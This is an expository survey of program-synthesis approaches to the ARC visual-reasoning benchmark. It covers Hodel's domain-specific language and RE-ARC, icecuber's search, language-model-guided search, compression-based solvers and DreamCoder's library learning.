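# Program synthesis for ARC: hand-built languages, search and library learning

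## ARC puzzles and the languages written to solve them

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of visual puzzles that tests whether a solver can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, released it in 2019, and since 2024 it has had its own annual competition, the ARC Prize. For about five years, computers did much worse on it than people. One of the oldest ideas for improving their performance is to have the computer write a short program for each puzzle in a small programming language designed for these puzzles.

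Chollet (2019) introduced the ARC puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, where he argued that skill at a single task is poor evidence of intelligence, since a designer can produce any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so he gave every task its own rule and very few examples, and tried to specify in advance what a solver may already know.

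### The task format

An ARC task usually has two to five demonstration pairs, each consisting of an input grid and its correct output grid. A grid is a rectangle of at most 30 by 30 cells, and every cell has one of ten colours, which the data files store as the digits 0 to 9. The solver then receives a test input without its output. It must construct the missing grid, including its height and width, and gets credit only if every cell is right. Chollet's original rules allowed three attempts per test input, and the ARC Prize allows two.

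Task 00d62c1b, from the training set, is a typical easy task. Its inputs show green outlines on a black background, and its outputs are the same pictures with the black areas inside the outlines coloured yellow. The grids come with no written instructions.

The 2019 collection is now called ARC-AGI-1. It has 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks (generally harder), 100 semi-private tasks and 100 private tasks. The ARC Prize organisers test commercial models on the semi-private tasks, so the models' providers can see those questions. They never release the private tasks. Anyone can train on a published puzzle or tune a solver to it by hand, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which set it comes from.

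ARC-AGI-2 (2025) keeps the grid format but has harder tasks, whose rules often combine several steps or change with context. ARC-AGI-3 (2026) replaces the grid pairs with interactive games in which the player must discover the rules and the goal by acting.

Chollet limited what a solver may know beforehand to "core knowledge", a term from developmental psychology for the basic ideas that people have from birth or very early childhood. *Capturing Sparks of Abstraction for the ARC Challenge* (2024) traces his list of these ideas to work by Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler in 2007. The list includes the idea of an object as something that holds together, persists and affects other things by touching them. It also includes goals, counting and small-number arithmetic, and elementary geometry such as lines, symmetry, and inside versus outside. No task may depend on reading English or on knowing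 what a traffic light means. This restriction makes a special-purpose language for ARC look feasible, because a programmer could hope to write down such a short list.

### Programs and direct answers

Program synthesis, which ARC researchers also call induction, means finding a program *f* that turns every demonstration input into its output, then running *f* on the test input. In transduction, a solver, nearly always a neural network, predicts the output grid directly from the demonstrations and the test input. The practical advantage of a program is that a computer can run it on the demonstrations and reject it if a single cell is wrong, while there is no comparable check for a directly predicted grid.

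A domain-specific language, or DSL, is a small programming language for one kind of problem, and its basic operations are called primitives. For ARC, these might be "rotate the grid" or "list the objects". *CodeIt* (2024), which describes a program-writing system for ARC, likens the prior knowledge a well-designed DSL gives a solver to what psychologists call core knowledge in humans. Such a DSL also makes programs shorter, which makes them easier to find.

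Chollet sketched a solver along these lines in 2019. It would need a DSL that can express a solution to any ARC task, with core knowledge in its primitives. He expected this DSL to be difficult to write, since nobody can list all possible ARC tasks. For each task, the solver would generate candidate programs that reproduce the demonstration pairs, reusing fragments that proved useful on earlier tasks. It would then rank the candidates by simplicity or likelihood, perhaps with a criterion learned from past solutions, and run the best three on the test input, one for each attempt.

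The usual measure of simplicity is description length, the number of bits needed to write something down. If a language has 160 equally likely primitives, naming one takes log₂ 160, or about 7.3 bits. More generally, if a model assigns program *p* probability P(*p*), the most efficient code uses −log₂ P(*p*) bits for it, so the program with the shortest description is also the most probable. Researchers disagree about where the probabilities should come from.

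Chollet warned, however, that the simplest program that fits the demonstrations will often fail on the test input. Suppose the output in three demonstrations keeps only the largest object, which happens to be red each time. "Keep the red object" is a shorter program than "keep the largest object" because it doesn't need to measure size, and it fits all three demonstrations. But it gives the wrong answer if the largest object in the test grid is blue.

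His definition of generalisation difficulty puts a number on this:

GD = H(S | S₀) / H(S)

Here S is the shortest program that solves the whole task, S₀ is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples, and H measures the length of the shortest program that produces its argument. H(S | S₀) is the amount of new code needed to turn S₀ into S. If the simplest fit is already the right rule, GD is about zero. If S₀ doesn't help in writing S, GD is about one. The warning applies to all the program solvers below, because they can check a program only against the demonstrations.

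### Hodel's language

Michael Hodel published a DSL for ARC in 2023 that others are still using in late 2026. *Domain Specific Language for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-DSL-LLM)* (mdda, 2024), a modified copy of the language, restates its two aims. The language should be expressive enough for arbitrary ARC tasks, and it should have only a few primitives, each useful for many tasks. These aims conflict, because a primitive made for one awkward puzzle would make the language more expressive but be of little use for other tasks.

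The result is a library of ordinary Python functions. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) count 160 of them in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*. Every function has declared input and output types. A grid is a tuple of rows of integers. An object is a set of cells, each with a colour and a position. A set of positions without colours is a separate type, "indices", and the umbrella type "patch" includes both, so one function can shift or measure either. The values are immutable, so a function that recolours a grid returns a new grid instead of changing the original.

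Many primitives are basic geometry or bookkeeping, like `rot90` for a quarter turn, `height`, or `leastcolor` for the rarest colour. Others are clearly tailored to ARC. `gravitate` computes how far one shape must move to rest against another, and `outbox` gives the ring of cells just outside a shape. `shoot` draws a line from a cell in a given direction for 42 steps, far enough to leave any legal grid.

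Some primitives build functions out of other functions. `compose(f, g)` returns a function that applies *g* and then *f*. `fork(outer, a, b)` returns one that applies *a* and *b* to the same input and passes both results to *outer*. mdda gave `fork` the clumsier but much clearer name `combine_two_function_results`. The solutions need these primitives because Hodel wrote them in a very restricted style, in which each line makes one function call and gives the result a new name, without nested calls or loops. Applying an operation to every object that meets a condition therefore requires a primitive that takes a function as an argument.

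Hodel also wrote solutions in this style to all 400 training tasks. The one for 00d62c1b has six lines. `I` is the input grid and `O` the output.

| Line | Effect |
|---|---|
| `x1 = objects(I, T, F, F)` | Splits the grid into connected regions of a single colour. |
| `x2 = colorfilter(x1, ZERO)` | Keeps the black regions (colour 0). |
| `x3 = rbind(bordering, I)` | Makes a test: does a region touch the edge of this grid? |
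| `x4 = compose(flip, x3)` | Negates the test: true if the region does not touch the edge. |
| `x5 = mfilter(x2, x4)` | Keeps the black regions that pass, and merges their cells into one set. |
| `O = fill(I, FOUR, x5)` | Colours those cells yellow (colour 4) in a copy of the input. |

The program finds black regions that do not reach the edge, without using the concept "inside". Where green is the only other colour, such a region must be surrounded by green.

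The first line gives `objects` three true-or-false settings. `T` requires each region to have one colour. The first `F` counts cells as connected only when they share a side. The task depends on this because some of the green outlines touch only corner to corner. If diagonal connections were allowed, the black inside would join the background through those corners, and the program would find nothing to fill. The last `F` makes `objects` keep the background colour. Black is usually the background here, so discarding it would delete the regions the program needs to find.

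`bordering` takes two arguments, a shape and a grid. In the third line, `rbind` fixes the grid, leaving a function of one argument that `mfilter` can apply to each region.

### Expressing a solution and finding one

Hodel wrote these programs by hand. His repository contains a language and a set of answers, and in *arc-dsl*, a web note on its contents, Santilli points out that it does not appear to include any program synthesis. It supplies only the first step in Chollet's sketch. The phrase "solves all 400 training tasks" describes these handwritten programs, though it sounds like a solver's score.

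Finding such a program is much harder than writing one. The six lines above use eight primitive names, counting the ones that serve as arguments. There are 160⁸, or roughly 4 × 10¹⁷, ways to choose eight names in order, even before choosing colours and variables. Types rule out most of these combinations, and good search methods avoid many more, which is how the solver icecuber could win the 2020 contest by brute force. But many candidates remain even close to a known answer. LeGris and colleagues listed every type-correct single-line edit to Hodel's 400 programs and got 16,661,032 candidates, about 42,000 per program. Generating and running them took about 16 hours on 52 processor cores.

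The DSL's coverage of the 400 training tasks is weak evidence that its primitives are generic, because those are the tasks for which Hodel wrote his solutions. Tasks he did not solve are a better test. LeGris and colleagues also needed solutions to the public evaluation tasks for their study, so they had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write them in Hodel's language, with five of his solutions as examples each time. It succeeded on 361 of the 392 tasks they tried. Those puzzles have been public since 2019, so this is not a clean measure of Gemini's ability to discover rules. It is still good evidence about the language, because a correct program shows that the DSL can express the solution, however the model found it. The experiment does not show whether the other 31 failures were due to the language or the model.

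### RE-ARC: fresh examples of old tasks

Hodel's own evidence on reuse comes from a second project, RE-ARC, described in *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024). He wrote a generator for each of the 400 training tasks, a function that produces a new input-output pair obeying the task's rule each time it is called. He wanted RE-ARC for controlled experiments, which he thought the field lacked. For example, ten thousand examples of a task make it possible to study how many a learning method needs, which one can hardly do with three.

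The generators build each example from scratch, because rotating or recolouring the existing examples adds little variety and can break the rule. For example, if a picture of falling blocks is turned on its side, the blocks no longer fall down. The generators draw the grid size, colours, number of objects and other properties at random, and independently unless the rule links them. When the rule is easier to run backwards, the generator makes the output first and derives the input from it.

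Each generator has a verifier, a program that solves the task for any valid input. An example is kept only if the verifier produces the generator's output from the same input. Hodel wrote the verifiers entirely in his DSL, often starting from the 2023 solutions, but they had to handle much more variety than those solutions did. They also work on the original examples, with exceptions in 11 tasks. In five of these, the originals contained bugs or Hodel slightly changed the rule; in the other six, the verifier fails on one original example.

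The median verifier makes 18 calls to DSL primitives, while the median generator makes 22 and has 40 lines of code. At least half of the 400 verifiers make 18 or more calls, so the full set contains at least 3,600 calls, an average of at least 22 for each of the 160 primitives. This fits the aim of a small vocabulary with heavy reuse, though a few very common functions may account for much of the total while others are used in only a handful of tasks.

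The generators also let an experimenter control difficulty by setting an interval between 0 and 1 that limits the random draws. If a grid can be 1 to 30 rows high, the interval [1/3, 1] restricts it to between 10 and 30. An experimenter can train a model on examples from the lower half of the range and test it on the upper half. Hodel calls this control brittle because the quantities interact. For example, a grid cannot have both the most objects and the largest ones. As an alternative, intended mainly as inspiration, he suggests scoring each example after it is generated with the formula (P/1800 + S/10 + O/P)/3, where P is the number of cells, S the number of colours and O the number of connected single-colour regions. The 1800 is the number of cells in two full-size grids.

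RE-ARC generates roughly 1,000 verified examples a second for the median task, and every generator can produce at least 10,000 different ones. It is unclear whether these are examples of the same task as the originals. Hodel aimed for the widest reasonable reading of each rule, such that most people who had seen only the original examples could solve any new one within three guesses. He says this is not guaranteed, and he did not test it on people. *ARC-GEN* (2025), which presents a rival generator, objects that RE-ARC draws from an extended version of each task, with freedoms in colour, size and number that the originals lack. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) likewise notes that the new examples may be much more diverse than the originals. This seems right, but whether it is a fault depends on the purpose. Handling unusual cases of a rule may help a model learn it more thoroughly, but using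 them to estimate how a model would do on ARC itself gives a distorted result.

Researchers have since trained neural solvers on RE-ARC. Hodel had proposed training one model for each task, and *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) did this with 302 models, training each on 400 examples of its task and testing it on further examples of the same task.

### Programs for wrong answers

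By the autumn of 2026, the best models were close to the ceiling on ARC-AGI-1. That November, LeGris and colleagues found a new use for Hodel's DSL, a language for solving the benchmark's training tasks. They used it to describe the mistakes that people and models make.

The human data came from H-ARC, a published record of more than 1,700 people attempting the 800 public tasks. The researchers removed blank answers, copies of a displayed grid and probable mouse slips, which left 7,402 wrong attempts by 1,387 people. For each distinct wrong grid, a Gemini model received the task, the DSL, a correct program and the wrong grid, and proposed changes to at most two, four or eight lines of the program, five times for each limit. The researchers ran every altered program on the test input and kept those that produced the person's wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells on grids of ten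 cells or more.

This method reproduced 49.1% of the wrong attempts, with programs that were on average about three line edits away from the correct one. On the training tasks, trying all single-line edits reproduced 25.8% of the wrong attempts, compared with 52.5% for the language model's proposals.

The programs behind the mistakes were also simpler. On the training tasks they were 19.1% shorter than Hodel's solutions, partly because the method can replace or remove lines but never adds any. As a control, the researchers ran the same procedure on correct answers, and those programs were 5.2% shorter. The most common kind of mistake was to apply the right operation with the wrong feature, which accounted for 45.2% of the reproduced attempts on the training tasks. In one task, the rule is to colour the odd shape out red and the rest blue. A frequent wrong answer matches a program that picks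 the rightmost shape, which works for the first two demonstrations but fails on the third.

Chollet's warning also applies to these data. In 1.7% of the reproduced attempts, the program fits every demonstration but gives a wrong test output. Another 20.9% match programs that fit only some of the demonstrations. LeGris and colleagues take this as a sign of satisficing, or settling for a rule that is good enough. The remaining 77.4% match programs that fit none of the demonstrations. It seems unlikely that so many people settled on a rule that failed every demonstration. Some may have understood the rule but applied it incorrectly, and the method cannot distinguish that from choosing a wrong rule.

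The researchers ran the same procedure on two models with public weights, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They ran GPT-OSS-120B at three settings of reasoning effort. People average 59.9% on the training tasks with a single attempt.

| Model and effort | Accuracy on training tasks | Wrong attempts reproduced | Shortening beyond the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 11.9 points |
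| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 72.3% | 54.4% | 18.6 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 51.0% | 59.3% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low | 25.0% | 62.8% | 29.3 points |

The last column includes only tasks on which people and all four configurations made mistakes. Weaker performance goes with simpler wrong rules, including within GPT-OSS-120B as its effort decreases. Models and people do poorly on different tasks. The rank correlation between their success rates is only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model configurations.

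To test how far the individual programs can be trusted, LeGris and colleagues planted 148 known errors in correct programs. With enough edits allowed, the method reproduced the wrong grid in all but one case, but it recovered the exact program they had planted only about two-thirds of the time, because different programs can draw the same grid. The averages therefore deserve more confidence than any single account of what one person was thinking. The measure of simplicity also depends on the choice of primitives. Hodel chose his for solving puzzles, and some of them, such as those that convert one data type into another, have no obvious counterpart in human thought. A rule's length in his language may therefore not match its difficulty for a person. LeGris and colleagues suggest that a system could learn a more human set of primitives automatically.

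## Searching for a program: icecuber and later symbolic solvers

Three years before Hodel published his handwritten solutions, Johan Sokrates Wind wrote a solver that finds its own programs. Wind competes as "icecuber" on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, and the solver usually goes by the same name. It uses brute-force search and no machine learning, and it won Kaggle's first ARC contest in spring 2020.

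### How icecuber works

Wind's language has 42 functions that change an image, for example by cropping it, filling in the inside of objects or erasing a colour. Some functions have several versions. Erasing a colour, for instance, has one for each of the ten colours. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, count 142 transformations in all and describe how the solver uses them.

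The solver standardises the task's colours and guesses the size of the output grid. It then applies every transformation to all the input grids, including the test input. Each transformation produces a "piece", a set of grids with one for each input. The solver applies the transformations again to these pieces, building chains of up to four steps. A piece that matches the correct output in every demonstration is a candidate solution, and it already contains an answer for the test input.

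Often no single piece matches, so the solver tries to assemble the output by laying several pieces over one another like transparent sheets. It takes a random subset of the demonstrations and repeatedly adds the piece that best matches the cells still unexplained, to minimize the number of wrong cells. In the puzzle with the green outlines, one piece might be the input itself and another the insides of the outlines, painted yellow. Laying the second over the first produces the output.

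Finally, the solver ranks its candidates by a rough measure of complexity and submits the best three.

Wind also gave the solver altered copies of the demonstrations. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) reports that flipping the grids along the diagonal and remapping their colours made both top programs in the contest more successful. A diagonal flip turns rows into columns, so an operation that works only along rows can then handle columns too. Remapping helps when demonstrations follow the same rule in different colours. For example, if the important shape is red in one grid and blue in the next, giving both the same colour lets a single colour-specific operation fit them.

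### Why the search stops at four steps

There are 142³, or about 2.9 million, chains of length three and about 407 million of length four. A fifth step would bring the number to 58 billion. Each extra step multiplies the work by 142, so a computer 142 times as fast could search only one step deeper in the same time.

Merging duplicates makes it practical to search chains of four steps. For example, rotating a grid by 180 degrees twice gives back the original, so the solver links that result to the piece it already has and builds nothing further on the copy. Three rotations, two mirror flips and the diagonal flip make six operations, which form 1,296 chains of length four. Because there are only eight ways to turn or flip a grid, those chains lead to at most eight different results. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee put the number of pieces in the graph at up to 10 million, about a fortieth of the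 number of four-step chains. Merging loses no answers, because each piece includes the transformed test grid and two chains merge only if they would have given the same answer.

The remaining pieces still multiply with depth, so Wind left out operations that combine two images. With 10 million pieces, a single two-image operation would have to try 10¹⁴ ordered pairs. Stacking gives some of the same benefit with less computation, because it combines images only after the search has finished and looks only for those that fill gaps in the output.

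### The 2020 result

Wind's solver scored 20.6% on the private tasks with three attempts per task. The runner-up used a genetic algorithm over 50 hand-made operations and scored 19%. Together, the two programs reached about 31%. No deep-learning entry scored above 1%. Wind's solver scores 39% on the 400 public evaluation tasks, which are easier to prepare for.

Wind wrote that he did not feel his solution "brings us closer to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Ferré (2021), in *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge*, agreed that searching for chains from a fixed set of operations could hardly scale to larger sets of tasks. The organisers had reportedly been confident that nobody would solve even 20 of the 100 private tasks, so the result was a surprise, but Wind achieved it with well-chosen operations and fast code.

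The contest also leaked information about its private tasks. The main complaint in a contestant's account, Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark*, is that all 100 private tasks counted towards the leaderboard during the contest. Contestants never saw the tasks, but they could fit their languages to them by trial and error, keeping an operation that raised their score and removing one that didn't.

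Moskvichev and colleagues later tested how well the solver handled particular concepts. Their ConceptARC benchmark has 160 tasks in 16 groups. Each group covers one concept and has 30 test inputs. They deliberately made the tasks easier than the original ARC tasks.

| Concept | icecuber | People |
|---|---|---|
| Extend to boundary | 77% | 93% |
| Filled and not filled | 73% | 96% |
| Above and below | 70% | 90% |
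| Move to boundary | 37% | 91% |
| Order | 27% | 83% |
| Copy | 23% | 94% |

Across all 16 groups, icecuber averages about 51%, some 40 percentage points below people. It does well at extending lines and recognising filled shapes, where a ready-made operation may perform most of the transformation. It does very badly at copying an object to a particular place, perhaps because its chains of single-image operations are poorly suited to working out where the object should go. Even in one of its best groups, it fails on nearly a quarter of the simple examples, which suggests that it lacks a general concept of "extend to the boundary".

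People and icecuber also make different mistakes. In one copying task, a person put the object in the right place but deleted the original, while icecuber's answer showed no sign of copying.

### What brute force showed about the benchmark

Brute-force search improved after 2020. In the 2024 contest, a single brute-force entry by the competitor alijs scored 40% on the private set and took third place, with two attempts per test input instead of the three allowed in 2020.

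Together, the 2020 entries solved 49% of the private tasks, counting each task that at least one entry solved. No single solver could have achieved this score, because the entries made far more than three guesses per task between them and nobody would have known which to submit. But it shows that, even with 2020 methods, at least one entrant's hand-made operations and search could find the rules for about half the tasks. A score below 50% on ARC-AGI-1 was therefore poor evidence that a solver could adapt to something new.

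The designers of ARC-AGI-2 responded by removing the puzzles that brute force could solve, as Case and Danger recount in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. The designers also tested the puzzles' difficulty on people. Most of the new puzzles combine rules, which makes the search far longer. If two rules each need four of Wind's transformations, the whole program needs eight, and there are about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ chains of that length.

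Some puzzles also define their own symbols. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the public evaluation set, in which a legend pairs colours with numbers of holes. Each grey shape takes the colour listed for its number of holes, or disappears if the legend has no match. Because the legend changes from grid to grid, a program can't use fixed colours and has to look up each shape in the legend.

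### Guiding the search with a language model

A search can go deeper if it tries likely programs first. DreamCoder, a system that also learns new operations, trains a neural network to suggest likely programs. A language model could do this too, but calling it at every step of a search with millions of steps would take a great deal of compute. *NARCISSUS* (Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith, 2026) calls a language model only before the search begins.

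For each task, the model is given the examples and the grammar of Hodel's language, and writes a handful of guesses at the whole program. Many are wrong or invalid. Narcissus turns each guess into a tree, replaces the invalid parts with blanks and keeps the rest. Any fragment that appears at least twice becomes an extra operation for that task. An ordinary search then assembles programs, runs them on the examples and stops at the first one that fits them.

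Whenever the search has to fill a blank, it scores each possible operation:

score = s/c + u/n + z + 1

Here c is the number of guesses that have the same operations on the path from the top of the program down to the blank, and s is how many of those put this operation there. If ten guesses begin with `fill` and six of them use `mfilter` to choose the cells, `mfilter` gets 0.6 from the first term. If c is zero, the term is zero. The second term is the share of all n guesses that contain the operation anywhere. The third, z, is between 0 and 1 and is highest when the program is about as long as the guesses.

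The final 1 ensures that an operation absent from every guess still has a chance. The other terms add up to at most 3, so the highest score is at most four times the lowest. This helps when the guesses are bad. On 587 bit-manipulation tasks, where the model's guesses solved only about 1%, Narcissus solved 350 and unguided search solved about 300. A "static" guide, which uses only how often each operation occurs in the guesses, solved at most 102.

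On 100 ARC tasks, with guesses from a reasoning model by the Chinese company DeepSeek and a limit of a million programs or five minutes per task, the results were:

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Unguided search | 4 |
| Static guide, genetic search | 10 |
| Static guide, bottom-up search | 12 |
| The model's own valid programs | 13 |
| Narcissus | 40 |

The threefold gain over the model's own programs is impressive, since Narcissus makes no further calls to the model. But Hinnerichs and colleagues count a task as solved when a program reproduces the examples given to the search, which is easier than predicting an unseen test grid. They also combine the search with a divide-and-conquer method that can write separate programs for different examples and join them with conditions. Because a task has only about three examples, such a program may come close to memorising them. They also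 do not name the set that the 100 tasks come from. The 40% is therefore useful for comparing methods within the experiment, but not for comparing Narcissus with icecuber or alijs.

Favole and colleagues describe a small test of a similar idea on ARC-AGI-2. In V. Dyachenko's system, a language model writes the starting programs and a genetic algorithm then modifies them without further help from the model. On 60 public evaluation tasks, the model alone solved two and the genetic search solved four more.

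### AlexNot: searching for short descriptions

Icecuber's main search checks only whether a piece reproduces the outputs, whereas description length can reward partial progress. In 2021 Ferré built a solver that describes the input grids as objects on a background, and the output grids in terms of those objects. It tries to minimize the combined length of these descriptions and a list of any cells they get wrong. Explaining one more rectangle shortens the list, so the solver can measure progress well before it has the whole rule. With 30 seconds per task, this early version solved 29 of the 400 training tasks and 6 of the 400 public evaluation tasks.

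Case and Danger's AlexNot (2026) also looks for programs that compress the demonstrations. It uses an evolutionary search, which keeps and modifies the better candidates. Hand-written pattern detectors based on core knowledge guide the search, and the system has no neural network. It keeps many weighted explanations instead of just one, which is sensible when several rules fit the demonstrations.

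AlexNot scores 13.33% on the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set, equivalent to 16 of its 120 tasks. It takes 30 CPU-seconds per task, which costs $0.000035. Case and Danger compare this with the top three private scores of 2025, which ARC Prize lists as 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%, at about $0.20 per task. That is more than 5,000 times AlexNot's cost. The comparison of scores is much weaker than the comparison of costs, because AlexNot was tested on public tasks and the 2025 winners on private ones.

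AlexNot is fast enough to run alongside another solver within the contest's time limit. Case and Danger ran it with NVARC, the neural solver that won in 2025, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the public Kaggle leaderboard. NVARC alone scored 24.0%, but on the private set. The public leaderboard uses the semi-private set, so the difference between the two scores does not measure what AlexNot added.

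### Evolving the parser along with the program

The same rule can be short or long depending on how a solver divides up the picture. Moving a shape takes one operation if the solver treats it as one object, and several if it treats it as a collection of cells. Most solvers fix the way they divide the picture in advance. FairlySymbolic, which Favole and colleagues released in November 2026, evolves it together with the program.

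Each candidate has three parts. A parser turns the grid into objects and relations between them, using 44 adjustable settings such as whether diagonal contact joins two cells. A program of at most five rules selects objects and acts on them. A "projector" draws the result as a grid, choosing the background and which objects go on top. In one training task, coloured dots have to slide to a grey bar and turn grey. The evolved solution has only two rules: slide everything except the largest object towards the largest object until something blocks it, then colour everything grey.

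The search begins with simple candidates and random ones, then mutates and recombines them in a population of 40. To compare wrong answers, it uses this distance:

d = min(1, (dₙ + 2dₘ + d꜀ + dₛ + 0.5d_b) / 5.5) + 0.3dₚ

The terms in the large bracket compare the number of objects, how well they match up, and their colours, shapes and bounding boxes. The last term, dₚ, counts wrong cells. A program that draws the right shape one cell too far to the left therefore gets credit for the shape, even though many cells may be wrong.

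With two attempts per test input and 64 minutes per task, the solver obtained these results:

| Task set | Tasks | Reproduced all demonstrations | Solved the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 training | 400 | 258 | 197 |
| ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation | 400 | 164 | 110 |
| ARC-AGI-2 training, new tasks | 233 | 55 | 20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation | 120 | 10 | 3 |

FairlySymbolic also scored 2.5% on the ARC-AGI-2 semi-private set. Its 27.5% on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set is below icecuber's 39%, though icecuber had three attempts. AlexNot's 13.33% and FairlySymbolic's 2.5% on the ARC-AGI-2 public set are easier to compare because the tasks are the same. AlexNot solved about five times as many tasks in less than a hundredth of the time, so a lack of computing time probably doesn't explain FairlySymbolic's low score there.

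The ablations, in which the researchers removed parts of the method, do show that its search is better than guessing. With two minutes per ARC-AGI-1 training task, the full version solved 184 of 400 tasks. It solved 153 when the score counted only perfectly reproduced demonstrations, even though this simpler score allowed 50% more generations. Random search solved 107 tasks, or 92 without its final stage of small local improvements.

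Longer programs were less reliable. When the solver found a program that fit the demonstrations of an ARC-AGI-1 training task, it also solved the test 95% of the time if the program had one rule, 77% with two, 64% with three and 47% with four or more. One reason may be that harder tasks need longer programs. But there are also many more long programs than short ones, so more of them fit the demonstrations by accident, which is the problem Chollet warned about. Faster computers would not remove this second limit on depth. When Favole and colleagues raised the time per task from 14 to 64 minutes, the solver found fitting programs for ten ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation tasks instead of seven, but it still solved three.

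Adding operations by hand helped on ARC-AGI-1 but not on ARC-AGI-2. Favole and colleagues used ConceptARC to find out what their language lacked, and extended it until the score there rose from 36.9% to 99.4%. Because they built the extensions for those tasks, that score doesn't show whether the new operations are useful elsewhere. The gain on ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation, from 73 solved tasks to 110, is better evidence that they are. On ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation, the number of solved tasks stayed at three.

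Colour legends are one of the solver's remaining gaps. In an ARC-AGI-1 task with a legend, it found a sequence of selections and recolourings that fit both demonstrations without using what the legend meant. Its language has no direct way to express "look up the colour here and apply it there". Favole and colleagues suggest that ARC-AGI-2 may require library learning, so that a solver can build and reuse such operations itself.

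## Learning new building blocks: DreamCoder and its successors

In library learning, a solver looks for fragments that recur in the programs it has already found and turns them into new primitives for later tasks. Several ARC solvers take this idea from DreamCoder, a general program-synthesis system by Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021). They tested it on eight kinds of problem, including list processing, drawing and physics equations, but not on ARC.

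### Wake, abstraction and dreams

DreamCoder starts with a basic language and a collection of tasks, typically 100 to 200 of them. It then cycles through three phases.

In the wake phase, DreamCoder searches for programs that solve the tasks. A neural network estimates from a task's examples which functions the solution is likely to use, and the search tries the most probable programs first. DreamCoder keeps up to five correct programs for each task.

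Abstraction sleep compresses these programs into new primitives. The structure that two programs share is often hard to see in their code. For example, a program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts 1 from every number have few meaningful fragments in common if both work through the list by recursion. DreamCoder therefore considers many ways of rewriting each program. One of them separates the code that goes through the list from the code that changes each number. This exposes `map`, a function that applies any operation to every item of a list. This example has about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings, and listing them one by one would take centuries. DreamCoder represents them all in a graph of about a million nodes, which it can compute in minutes.

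Dream sleep trains the neural network on two kinds of task. "Replays" are real tasks paired with the programs that solved them. For a "fantasy", DreamCoder assembles a random program from the library and runs it, which produces an invented task with a known solution. A hundred or so real tasks are far too few to train a large network, but DreamCoder can generate unlimited fantasies.

The phases reinforce one another. A better library produces more useful fantasies, and a better-trained network solves more tasks, which gives the next round of compression more programs to compress. In list processing, DreamCoder learned about 20 operations from 109 tasks. One of them finds the *n*th largest number in a list by calling simpler functions that DreamCoder had learned earlier. DreamCoder used this operation in a program that sorts a list with only five function calls, which it found in under ten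 minutes. The same program takes 32 calls in the original language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it.

### The price of a new primitive

The computation a search needs is roughly the number of plausible choices at each step (breadth) raised to the power of the number of steps (depth). A new primitive reduces depth but increases breadth.

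A language with 30 primitives that can follow one another in any order has 30⁶, or 729 million, six-step programs. If three of the steps in the program we want become one new primitive, the program has four steps and is one of only 31⁴, or about 924,000, so the search space is almost 800 times smaller. But programs that don't use the new primitive become harder to find, so a useless primitive slows down every search. A six-step program that doesn't use it is now one of 31⁶, or about 888 million, and takes about 22% more work to find.

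The neural network is meant to reduce the number of choices the search has to try. If it could narrow the 31 choices to ten plausible ones at each step, only 10,000 four-step programs would remain.

To decide which primitives are worth adding, DreamCoder uses description length. In its simplest form, which comes from a 2020 version of the *DreamCoder* paper by Ellis, Wong and colleagues, the aim is to find the library L that minimises

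−log₂ P(L) + Σₓ min_ρ [ −log₂ P(x | ρ) − log₂ P(ρ | L) ]

The first term is the length of the library in bits. P(L) is the library's prior probability, which is proportional to e^(−λs), where s is the total size of the library's functions and λ sets the penalty per unit of size. The sum runs over the tasks x, and for each task the minimum is taken over ρ, the rewritings of the program that solved it, to find the one with the smallest total. P(x | ρ) is 1 if the program reproduces the examples and 0 if it doesn't, so its term is zero for a correct program and infinite for a wrong one, which rules the wrong one out. P(ρ | L) is the probability of writing the program with this library, so −log₂ P(ρ | L) is the program's length in bits.

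In the example above, if all primitives are equally likely, a step takes 4.91 bits in the old language and 4.95 in the new one. A program that uses the new primitive shrinks from 29.4 bits to 19.8, which saves 9.6 bits. But the library must also include the primitive's definition. If that takes as many bits as three ordinary steps, or 14.7 bits, a fragment that appears in only one program isn't worth adding. If two such programs use the primitive, it saves 4.5 bits overall. Sixteen other six-step programs, each now 0.28 bits longer, would cancel that saving.

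DreamCoder reduces this penalty by learning a weight for each function, so a rarely used primitive takes up little probability mass. The 2021 version of the objective penalizes each additional weight.

### DreamCoder on symmetry puzzles

A group at MIT first showed, on six artificial tasks, how DreamCoder's compression might help with ARC. In *Dreaming with ARC*, Banburski, Gandhi and colleagues (2020) gave DreamCoder four primitives: two rotations, "draw a line down" and "move an object down". The tasks were to draw a line or move an object left, right or up. DreamCoder solved them by rotating the grid, acting downwards and rotating it back. The compressor then turned this pattern into a general primitive, "apply any action to the left", and did the same for right and up. These new primitives are more general than any in the original language, because they also work with actions DreamCoder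 has not yet seen.

The researchers then chose 36 ARC training tasks that involve symmetry. They gave DreamCoder five primitives: flip vertically, rotate clockwise, overlay two grids, stack two grids vertically and take the left half. It solved 16 tasks in the first round. After compression it solved 17 in the same amount of time, then 19, and 22 after the last round. One of the new primitives puts two grids side by side by reflecting each along its diagonal, stacking them and reflecting the result. DreamCoder needed four rounds to solve one of the hardest tasks, which requires mirroring the input four ways.

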